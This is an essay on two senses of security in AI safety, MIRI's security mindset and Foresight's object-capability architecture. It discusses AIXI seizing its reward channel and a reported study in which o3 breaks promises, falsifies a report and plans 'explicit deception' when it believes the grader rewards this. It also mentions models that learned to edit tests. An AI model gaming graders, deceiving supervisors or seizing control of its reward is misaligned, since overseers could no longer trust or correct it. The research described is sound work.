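# Two meanings of computer security in AI safety: security mindset and secure architecture

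## What "security" means to two groups of AI risk thinkers

People who write about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence use the word "security" in two senses, both of which come from computer security. The first is a habit of mind in which the designers of an AI search their own design for the assumption that will turn out to be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made this sense familiar. The second is a way of building systems in which engineers limit what each program, person or AI can do to the rest, so that none of them needs to trust the others much. Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a research organisation with offices in San Francisco and Berlin, argue for this approach. A third common use of the word, protecting a laboratory's AI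 models from theft, is a separate subject.

### Accidents and adversaries

Computer security deals with failures that somebody causes on purpose, while most engineering guards against accidents, such as a user typing the wrong thing, a disk wearing out or lightning striking a power line. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Introduction to Secure Systems* defines an adversary as an entity that intentionally breaks into systems to steal, blackmail, have fun or test the defences.

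In 1995, the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described the difference in *Programming Satan's Computer*. Ordinary programmers work on Murphy's computer, where whatever can go wrong by chance eventually will. But a network under an opponent's control, they wrote, may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

One of their examples is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight, while the central computers were busy. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, where the cash machine could check it. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew money from that person's account. He didn't need to break the encryption, because the bank had not tied the encrypted PIN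 to the account number. Random damage to a strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, so years of ordinary use might not have exposed the flaw. The thief made the change deliberately and taught others to do the same.

Expertise gives limited protection against this kind of mistake. Anderson and Needham studied exchanges of two to five messages, some of which contained errors that went unnoticed for more than a decade. Needham had helped design one of the faulty exchanges, and seventeen years passed before another researcher found an attack on it, in which an intruder sits between the two parties and relays their messages.

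The lesson applies even when the adversary isn't malicious. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) argues that the danger comes from any process that searches for unusual outcomes, and a capable AI is such a process even if nobody built it to attack anything.

### Alignment, singletons and multipolar worlds

Alignment means making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. Programmers have always had trouble getting machines to do what they meant. The worry about advanced AI is that a system might be better at pursuing a slightly wrong goal than people are at correcting it, which would put its makers in the position of the British bank.

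How much damage such a system could do depends partly on how much of the world it controls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for the extreme case, which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including threats from inside. A world government or a single AI could fit the definition. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which many agents hold power and none can dominate the rest. Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* describes such scenarios as ones in which no single AI or agent takes over.

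People disagree about whether one superintelligence or several would be safer. *The polarity problem*, a philosophy paper, suggests that several would be safer because humans would be less likely to lose their power altogether. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* criticizes most forecasts of fast AI progress for leaving this possibility out. In those forecasts, power ends up in one place, either because a government and the leading laboratories join forces, in the hopeful versions, or because a single AI escapes control, in the grim ones.

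### Schneier's essay

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier did much to popularize the phrase "security mindset", though LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people in AI safety write, leaves open who coined it. In March 2008, Schneier published a short essay in *Wired* and on his blog, Schneier on Security, where it is titled *The Security Mindset*.

Schneier's essay opens with a children's ant farm that he once unpacked with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address and send to the company, which would then mail some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address on the card. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that links it to one owner. Owners are meant to paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier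 thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

In both cases the product works as its designers planned. The ant company assumed that whoever fills in the card wants the ants. SmartWater depends on people painting only what they own. Schneier claimed that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security people think about how to make them fail, and that the second way of thinking comes naturally to few people. He suspected that it is harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, so he was curious about a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car after she gave only her last name.

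Some readers immediately objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, answered by distinguishing natural failures from malicious ones. A structural engineer asks what happens if the sideways force on a building exceeds some figure, while a security professional asks what happens if an intelligent being deliberately games the system. Cahalan added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. Enthusiasts for the phrase "security mindset" tend to leave out this caution.

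### What MIRI wanted from the phrase

Yudkowsky, whom MIRI (2017) described as its senior research fellow, did the most to bring Schneier's phrase "security mindset" into AI safety. The motivation was a complaint, made in MIRI's short post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, that writers on the ethics and safety of AI kept asking how a proposed solution would work when they should have asked how it would fail.

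The post's example is a cautious-sounding proposal to build an AI that is very good at prediction and only answers questions in text, choosing whichever answer it predicts will lead to the questioner's goal. Viliam Bur, a commenter, imagined a patient asking how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI replies that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, because it predicts that the patient will believe this and commit suicide. That would eliminate the disease at no cost, so the AI would have succeeded completely by its own standard. As with SmartWater, nothing has malfunctioned. The designers asked for something different from what they wanted, and a strong search found an answer that satisfied only the request.

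Yudkowsky made the comparison more fully in LessWrong's *AI safety mindset*, a reference page that uses AIXI as its main case. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence that aims only to maximise a number arriving on a reward channel. Hutter imagined that the AI's creators would control the channel and so train the AI to behave. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel from its creators. Yudkowsky comments that nobody can call this a malfunction, since it follows from AIXI's formal description.

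He was careful to say where the analogy stops. In computer security, the opponent already exists and the defender can't choose it. An AI's makers choose what they build, and if they do it properly, the AI is not an opponent. So they use the security mindset to check a goal before giving it to the AI. They ask what a clever agent would do with that goal, and if the answer is bad, they choose a different one.

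MIRI also used the security mindset as a standard for judging researchers, and the post lists it among the traits MIRI looked for in people it might hire. The LessWrong page describes an initiation in which newcomers to MIRI tried to write a simple program that would do something useful on an imaginary computer of unlimited power or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. The senior researchers then argued about what the program would do. But MIRI warned against being "infinitely skeptical" of results that might help, and told readers to think in probabilities.

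### How Foresight came to computer security

Peterson and the engineer Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, and its first subject was nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, published the same year, Drexler predicted machines that would build products atom by atom. He also described the dangers, including careless accidents, arms races, and a "gray goo" of self-copying machines. The gray goo scenario made many scientists reluctant to take the idea seriously.

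Some of Drexler's remedies already look like secure architecture, a system designed to let untrusted parts work together while limiting the harm each can do. The Foresight Institute, in its account of its own history, mentions sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments and machines that could make only approved products. A stranger could safely use such a machine as long as the limit held, and software would presumably have to enforce that limit. In November 1995, the agenda for a gathering of the institute's members included computer security as important for developing nanotechnology safely.

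The two groups were connected from early on. When Foresight started a blog in May 2000, its first post announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, an early design document by Yudkowsky.

Miller brought the technical knowledge. Foresight Institute's *Mark S. Miller*, a biographical page, credits him as the main designer of the programming languages E and Dr. SES. In these languages a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, known as an object capability. Miller was a research scientist at Google, where, according to Brown University's *The 40th IPP Symposium*, he worked on Caja, a tool that lets a web page run code from strangers. He sat on the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript and is now chief scientist of Agoric, a company whose name comes from his work on markets among computer programs. He has spent most of his career on how to let programs work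 together when their owners have no reason to trust one another.

Foresight hoped that an answer would work for society as well as software. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) summarises the book that Duettmann, Miller and Peterson wrote on the subject. Duettmann writes that people want different things, and that some future participants in civilisation will have artificial minds and may want very alien things. No one can settle whose values are right, she argues, but people can still insist that dealings be voluntary. Anyone who expects to lose by a deal will then refuse it, so repeated dealings tend to make some people better off and nobody worse off.

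That argument depends on refusals working, and on a computer network they work only if the other party cannot break in and take what it wants. Duettmann therefore insisted on security at every level, from the hardware up to the screen the user sees. She also wanted this security to keep attackers from turning automated machinery into weapons. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, had already called trustworthy computer security a prerequisite for its proposals in 2017.

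The institute still funds work based on this view. Its 2026 call for grant proposals, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, lists the concentration of computing power, talent and decision-making alongside civilisation-destroying technology as a danger of AI, and offers typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Some of the money is for computers owned by individuals and communities. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* also describes a $10,000 prize for work that makes the secure way of doing something the easy way.

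### Four differences

The security mindset and secure architecture differ in what they examine. If an AI pays a company's bills, someone with MIRI's concerns would ask what the AI is trying to achieve, and which steps in the argument that it will pay honestly are guesses. Miller would ask which accounts it can reach. He might give it one account with a spending limit and no way to reach the others. He could do this without knowing much about how the AI thinks, which is an advantage when nobody knows much about it.

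They also distrust different parties. Yudkowsky mainly distrusts the designer, including himself. He tells of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggesting at a conference that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. The LessWrong page describes a much better way to earn that reward. The AI could set up devices that send it encrypted strings of zeros, which look random, and then reveal the key, allowing it to compress the data to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspected that Schmidhuber's mind had been unwilling to look for such an answer because he liked science and art. Foresight distrusts the other agents in the system, whether people, companies, governments or AIs. It does not have to think badly of any particular agent, since the limits apply to all of them.

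The two approaches also differ in timing. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive work comes before anyone switches the AI on, because a mistake in the goal of a very capable system may leave no chance to correct it. Secure architecture operates while many AIs are running, each time one requests something from another. People still have to build it beforehand, and Duettmann expected secure systems to develop within today's insecure software and gradually replace it, which could take a long time.

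Finally, success for Yudkowsky is an AI that does not try to do harm, while for Foresight it is an AI that can do little harm whatever its goals. The LessWrong page's test is to imagine that the AI knows everything and can do anything, and ask whether it would then hurt anyone. If it would, the design is wrong, however weak the AI is now. Containing the AI is allowed, but only in case the design turns out to be flawed.

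The bill-paying AI could meet either standard and fail the other. If it would not try to steal but had access to every account, a swindler might still empty them with a convincing false invoice. If it did try to steal but had access to only one small account, the company would lose little until the AI found a flaw in the software confining it.

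## The password file: security as scrutiny of one's own design

Yudkowsky explained the security mindset most fully in two dialogues published in 2017. The first, on MIRI's website, is mostly about passwords. Its speakers are Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber wonders why security should be a separate subject, since programmers already work hard to prevent crashes and she expects the same work to keep intruders out. Coral responds with an arithmetic argument.

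### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of data at a time, and 10^100 of the possible inputs make it do something its designer never intended. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. The bad inputs outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, but they are only one in every 10^2,300 inputs. If a billion random inputs arrive each second, the first bad one should take about 10^2,291 seconds to turn up, compared with the universe's age of roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

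Random testing will therefore never reveal the flaw, and neither will years of ordinary use, but an attacker who understands the program may have a much easier task. In one of the dialogue's examples, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some text and doesn't check whether the text fits. Text that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps the address of the instruction it will carry out next. If that address is eight bytes long, random data has one chance in 2^64 of matching the address the attacker wants, and at a billion attempts a second a match would take nearly 600 years on average. The attacker can instead work out the address and include it in the text.

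Amber concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral thinks this is almost right, but that the attacker's search for unusual states matters more than the attacker's intelligence. If a program has no bad states, a brilliant attacker does no better than a stupid one. So she would rather remove a bad state than rely on her ability to guard it.

### Seven keys or none

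The main example is the file where a computer keeps its users' passwords. A worried programmer might put the file in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal both. Coral objects that the computer has to decrypt the file whenever somebody logs in, so the computer already contains everything needed to recover the passwords, and an attacker might trick it into recovering them.

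She would store a one-way hash instead. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and a one-way hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The computer hashes each new password, stores the hash and discards the password. When the user logs in, the computer hashes whatever they type and compares the result with the stored hash. Somebody who steals the file gets only hashes, and typing a hash into the login screen doesn't work.

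But people choose bad passwords, and a thief can hash a list of common ones in advance and look for matches. To prevent this, the computer adds a few random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. In LessWrong's example, the password is "rainbow" and the salt is "Q4bL", so the computer stores the salt and the hash of "Q4bLrainbow". A ready-made table that includes the hash of "rainbow" is then useless. The thief can still guess "rainbow" and add the salt, but must repeat the work for every user with a different salt.

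Amber doesn't see why this differs in kind from her own plan, so Coral asks why she stopped at one hidden key. She could encrypt that key with a second one, hide the second, and continue until she had seven keys. Amber feels this would be silly but can't say why.

All seven keys are hidden on the same disk, so an attacker's chances of finding each one are not independent. If they were independent, and each were one in ten, an attacker would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But somebody who has found the first two has probably discovered how to read the disk directly, and can then find the other five. The real risk is close to the risk that somebody finds a way to read the disk, which might be one in ten or one in a hundred. Each hiding place also needs its own special code, and a bug in the code for the fourth key, for example, might let the attacker read the disk.

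Extra machinery has weakened real systems. The German Enigma cipher machine passed each letter through a set of rotating wheels. According to LessWrong's page, its makers added a reflector in 1926 that sent the letter back through the wheels a second time. This scrambled the message more, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

### Ordinary paranoia and the safety story

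Yudkowsky calls Amber's approach ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking them one by one. He gives it some credit, because many people, whom he calls "happy innocents", can't do it at all. If you asked an innocent what might go wrong with his home-made cipher, he might reply that it is so strong that anyone who loses the password will never see the data again.

The security mindset requires ordinary paranoia, but also the harder work of looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions. Yudkowsky thinks of a system's security as resting on a safety story, the reasoning and factual assumptions behind the belief that it is safe. The story for Amber's encrypted file includes the assumption that nobody will get both the file and the key. Hashing the passwords makes that assumption unnecessary.

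Coral would still stop people from reading the hashed file, in case the hash has a secret weakness and because they have no need to read it. She accepts extra defences as long as they don't make the whole system harder to understand, but she wants one main defence that should hold by itself. She expects that an intern at the US National Security Agency would need only an afternoon to break twenty home-made ciphers applied in sequence, though the amateur who applied them may think they can't all be breakable. She values simplicity, but would rather rely on two true assumptions than one false one.

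A story that Yudkowsky took from the blog Freedom to Tinker shows the difference between the two halves most clearly. Companies that didn't want replies to their automated emails often sent them from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com. Then somebody registered donotreply.com and began to receive the replies. These included bounced emails with the original text attached, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

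An ordinary paranoid might have thought of this attack, dismissed it as unlikely, and moved on to more urgent problems. Coral would have noticed that she was assuming the replies went nowhere without really knowing what happens to a bounced email. She would use an address she controls, or leave the original text out of bounced messages, rather than study the question. Similarly, the makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a security hole, even if nobody can see how to steal data with it, because a crash means the code doesn't behave as its programmers believed.

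Yudkowsky also offers an exercise, though Coral is only guessing that it will help. The designer writes down the safety story in purely factual terms, without words such as "safe", "enough" or "too hard", and then asks whether they believe each statement. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two statements, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses. There are about 1.1 × 10^15 possible results, so a trillion guesses would have less than a one in a thousand chance of success. Coral then breaks the second statement into three: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow just under 800 billion guesses.

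The exercise is useful because it can expose a mistake in Coral's own list. Her limits apply only to guesses made at the login screen. A thief with a copy of the hashed file can guess on their own computers, with no delay between guesses. At a billion guesses a second, they could try every 50-bit password in about 13 days. So 50 bits are enough only if the file stays private, which is the assumption that hashing was supposed to remove. The system needs longer passwords or a much slower hash.

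Amber never quite accepts that there are two kinds of thinking, and suspects that Coral is just better at having clever ideas. Coral concedes that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. The password example also makes the deeper skill look easier to apply than it is, because any security professional can look up the right answer, while no standard answer exists yet for advanced AI.

### Applying the method to AI

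Halfway through the dialogue, Yudkowsky steps out of character to describe a conversation about a self-improving AI. He wanted to measure how quickly it was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight and kept thinking unsupervised for hours. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that it shouldn't be anybody's job to guess. If a certain speed of improvement would make the system dangerous, he considered it the wrong system, whatever its actual speed.

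His alternative is to suspend the AI after a set amount of improvement, however quickly it happens, until a programmer has checked what changed. He would treat new abilities in the same way. The AI may use only methods that its operator has approved, and if it discovers a new one, it must wait for approval, so a sleeping operator causes only a delay. The more obvious arrangement, in which the AI may do anything that isn't on a forbidden list while an operator stands ready to switch it off, works only if the operator is awake, understands what is happening and reacts faster than the AI can do damage.

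An approved list resembles least authority, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, but Yudkowsky uses it so that the argument for safety needs fewer assumptions. The argument still assumes that somebody can define an amount of improvement and measure it correctly, and that the AI won't find a way to improve that the measure misses. He accepts that the system might fail through some other mistake, and says he would prefer that to a system that hurts people even when it works as intended.

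The same reasoning lies behind LessWrong's Omni Test, which checks whether the AI would hurt anyone if it were all-knowing and all-powerful. Failing the test counts as a design flaw even if the real AI is far too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up perfectly. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even if the planets were never going to line up, because the probe isn't supposed to crash.

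AIXI, a mathematical agent that tries only to maximize the number arriving on its reward channel, shows what can go wrong without the test. Suppose the number can be anything from 0 to 1, and AIXI's makers usually send 0.8 when it does good work. If AIXI seizes the channel, it can send itself 1 forever, but if it tries and fails, its makers switch the reward to 0 forever. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p on average and honest work is worth 0.8, so AIXI works honestly when p is below 0.8 and tries to seize the channel when p is above 0.8.

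AIXI's makers might watch it for years while p is 0.5 and see only good work. They would be relying on p staying below 0.8, perhaps without having written that down. They could put guards on the channel to lower p, but, as with the seven keys, they would be betting that they can think of every route before AIXI does. The Omni Test is to set p to 1 and consider what happens. Yudkowsky doubts that any barrier would hold against a superintelligence, so he wants the makers to discard this goal and look for another.

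### The sequel and the cost of security

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build trading drones. The drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods, using machine learning to set prices. The head of the company, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber asks whether somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give it away.

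Amber wants Coral to give Topaz a few tips. She thinks raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be well worth the trouble. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at a million to one. Very good advice, very politely given, might make his odds five times better, or 200,000 to one against. That would raise his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, and both round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. Plotted against effort, the chance of success forms an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve of the title, which is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle.

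Coral has several reasons for placing Topaz at the bottom. Everything an attacker can reach has to be robust, along with every part that interacts with it, so developers can't add security at the end. She says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu system does because its makers couldn't review that much code. She expects security to lengthen the development of a new kind of system by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less. She also thinks an outside adviser would lose too many arguments with the boss, so somebody with the security mindset should be a founder. In her view, investors who lack that mindset will struggle to recognise such a person.

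Her last reason is competition. If everybody has the same tools, however quickly one team can build something carefully, another can build it carelessly even faster. Topaz worries a good deal that competitors might reach the market first and misuse the drones. Coral comments that people fear their rivals much more often than they fear their own product.

Some readers thought the dialogue's argument applied too broadly. One, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, pointed out that banks and shops tolerate far more fraud than security experts would like, and seem right to do so, since they lose only a small, fairly predictable share of their income each year. Coral concedes most of this in the dialogue. She would worry less if each drone carried little cash, the company could repay every customer for a bad day, and somebody checked the paper receipts every evening. Her argument therefore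 depends on losses that nobody can cap or reverse. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI poses this kind of risk, but the drone dialogue gives no evidence for that.

Other readers suggested that the company run a copy of the system on an isolated machine and offer a reward, perhaps ten million dollars, for every hole found. The reply was that companies with such schemes often refuse to pay for flaws that look unimportant to the person in charge, who may be another Mr Topaz. One reader also described a medical equipment company that became reasonably good at security. It put one of its own managers in charge and sent him to courses and hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge which consultants and recruits were competent. That is one anecdote, but Yudkowsky invented the million-to-one odds, and the story suggests that some companies start out better at security and have time to improve.

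### Is a training process an adversary?

The most important objection concerns the step from computer security to AI. A commenter on LessWrong's page thought that Yudkowsky was conflating two assumptions. The first is that a system built to maximise something might do so extremely well. AIXI, for example, would achieve the high number its makers designed it to seek. The commenter found this assumption sensible and fairly easy to defend. The second concerns gradient descent, the procedure that produces most modern AI by adjusting a network's internal numbers in many small steps to improve its score. A network trained this way to do one thing may become an enemy by pursuing something else dangerously well. The commenter considered this assumption considerably more speculative and complained that the page gave no argument for it.

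Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, but the people it produced don't know this until they are taught it, and even then don't particularly care about it as a goal. He expects training to miss its target by default in the same way. This matters for security because a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one. Its makers would then be like a cryptographer who has fixed every hole they know about but can't tell how many are left.

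The commenter also pointed out that some proposals for controlling AI would fail for mundane reasons, such as making the AI a hundred times more expensive to run. The commenter preferred to find a few workable approaches first and then apply the security mindset to them, and guessed that the same order would have suited the early days of cryptography. Coral's warning about adding security at the end counts against this plan, although it is hard to scrutinise a design that does not exist yet.

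Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, made a more direct criticism in 2023. He argued that security is hard because attackers adapt. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will concentrate on the rest, and the defence will soon stop almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, no adversary responds by making the method worse, and gradient descent will work the same way tomorrow. Users do attack finished systems with clever prompts, but Pope saw no sign that the systems themselves were trying to break their rules.

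He also doubted that training a network to score well makes it want a high score. Language models learn by predicting text, yet they don't seem to seek out text that is easy to predict. And he thought the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children, the one case where people regularly try to give an intelligent being good values.

Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. One critic replied that this concession matters more than Pope allowed, because even if the rules of gradient descent are neutral, developers choose the training data and the score, and these choices determine whether the AI works against them. If only a few choices lead to a well-behaved AI, developers need the security mindset before training starts, when there is still no opponent. Pope thought a well-behaved AI was much easier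 to achieve, because large models learn so much from human text that they tend to interpret instructions correctly.

### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

Part of this disagreement can be tested by experiment. In July 2026, a team from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The team looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. They wanted to know whether the model learns to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards. They call the second tendency reward-seeking.

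Watching the model at work can't settle this, because both tendencies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. AIXI's makers had the same problem while p was below 0.8. The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They first had a language model write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages, that described the grader's preferences and those of another party. Then they trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards some feature f and the developers prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Finally, they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

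grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite).

A large positive gap means that the behaviour follows the grader even when the developers want something else.

The team included a second party because changing the model's beliefs about only one tended to make it infer that everybody else wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour proved little. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because models often recognise such a statement as a test and give the answer that makes them look good.

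The first set of features were ethically neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The team took four snapshots from an o3 training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot to cover three features, both directions, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gaps between those three parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The growth in the grader's advantage was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

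The team then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds it can't finish the job without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the job | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
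|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In odds, the measure Coral would prefer, the change of belief raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold for the early snapshot and nearly 70-fold for the late one. A second test, in which the model gets into trouble unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In one example the team picked out, the late model wrote in its reasoning that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, and then that the grader only runs the tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out.

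To check that the method measures what it is meant to, the team trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It was less reliable on other tasks, where the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three sets out of four. The team also borrowed two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

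These results make the commenter's second idea look less speculative. OpenAI wanted a model that solves problems honestly, and the run produced one whose honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Whether this is an example of the second idea depends on how one defines the purpose of the training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so a model that chases the score could equally be an example of the first idea, a request fulfilled too well. Either way, the developers didn't get what they wanted. But the study doesn't involve a malicious superintelligence, and its method can't even show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

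Pope's argument partly holds up. Nothing in the training run was plotting against OpenAI, and the grader gap grew because following the grader is a good way to score well on almost any task. His comparison of 99% success rates is weaker, because measuring those rates is itself a kind of grading. A model that behaves well because it thinks a grader is checking will pass, and its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves when nobody checks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that further training may not help, since it might only teach the model more about what the grader rewards. They haven't tested this prediction. The study also counts against Pope's doubt that training for a score produces a system that pursues the score, although his main examples were models trained to predict text,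 and o3's later training was of a different kind.

All the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Because the snapshots had no safety training, they don't show how OpenAI's released o3 would have behaved. The fake documents about one party may also have been more convincing than those about another. This could distort the size of any single gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, since every snapshot learned from the same documents.

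The team had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the method had failed. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure that it will work on more capable models, which might notice that somebody had planted the belief and hide their real preferences. By Pope's own standard, anyone testing such a model would face an adversary.

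## The capability desktop: security as limits on what programs can do

Around 2002, Miller and the programmer Marc Stiegler tried out secure architecture on an ordinary desktop computer, using a file manager called CapDesk and a web browser meant to stay safe even if one of its own parts attacked it.

### What a card game is allowed to do

Most operating systems attach to each file a list of the user accounts that may read or change it. A program runs under the account of the person who starts it and can do whatever that person can. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save a score. But it could also search the player's email and sell what it finds on eBay, and the operating system would still be working as designed. Similarly, a program that sorts a list of names needs only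 the list, but it runs with permission to delete every file its user owns.

The usual ways of giving programs less access are awkward. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out in *The Structure of Authority* (2005) that a fully isolated Solitaire program can't save the score. A sandbox gives the program a fixed set of permissions before it starts, when nobody knows which files the user will want to open. If the program can ask for more permissions as it runs, the user has to answer a stream of security questions.

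Their solution starts from two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command window gives the copying program two names, and the program looks up the files itself. Because the user might name any file, the program needs access to the user's whole file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command window opens the two files and gives the program two open connections. The program needs no other access, though Unix gives it full access anyway. Least authority becomes practical when pointing a program to a file also gives the program the right to use that file.

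Passing names around also creates a weakness known as the confused deputy. *Object capabilities and their benefits for web* (Koppmann, 2021) gives an example in which Alice isn't allowed to change a file, but Bob is, and Bob makes changes on request. Alice sends Bob the file's name, and the system checks Bob's permission and makes the change. If Alice had to send write access to the file instead of its name, she couldn't get the file changed this way, because she has no write access to send.

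### Passing capabilities on and taking them back

An object capability both identifies a resource and permits its use. In Miller's language E, a program consists of many small objects, each with its own private data. One object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it already holds. An object can't invent a reference the way a C program can, by treating a number as a memory address.

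An object may hold some references from the start, including any its creator supplies, and it gets a reference to anything it creates. Otherwise, it can get a reference only if another object sends one, and the sender must already hold references to both the recipient and the resource. For example, a text editor with access to a letter and a spelling checker can pass the letter to the checker. The sorting program receives a reference to the list in the same way, and nothing else. As Miller and Shapiro put it, "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, they can never affect each other, and a reviewer can establish this without reading most of the code.

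The sender can also pass on less authority than it has. Koppmann imagines a counter for the people in a building. The guard at the entrance gets a capability that can only add 1, and the guard at the exit gets a capability that can only subtract 1. Similarly, a file's owner can create a capability that allows reading the file but not writing to it.

The owner of a capability can lend it and withdraw it later. Critics used to claim this was impossible, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls a misconception. The owner keeps the original capability, gives the borrower access to a go-between that forwards each request, and can switch off the forwarding. The borrower's reference to the go-between then stops working, but the borrower keeps anything it has already copied.

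Koppmann shows how this works in a dozen lines of JavaScript, but the code contains a mistake. The go-between calls a function stored under the name `fn`, while the switch tries to clear a different name, `cap`. In the code as printed, using the switch would therefore leave the borrower's access intact. The architecture makes revocation possible, but programmers still have to write the revoker correctly and check that it works. Some go-betweens that are safe within one program are open to attack when the two parties run on different machines.

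### Confinement

Confinement applies the same rules to a program that nobody trusts. The host starts the program with a short list of references, and the program can affect the outside only through those. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close) describes a picture viewer that downloads extra components to read new image formats. The viewer gives each component the bytes of an image and accepts only a grid of pixels in return. The Joe-E language, a restricted version of Java that follows object-capability rules, also prevents the component from keeping any data between images. A malicious component can still draw the wrong picture, but it can't send the picture to anyone, delete a file or interfere with the next image.

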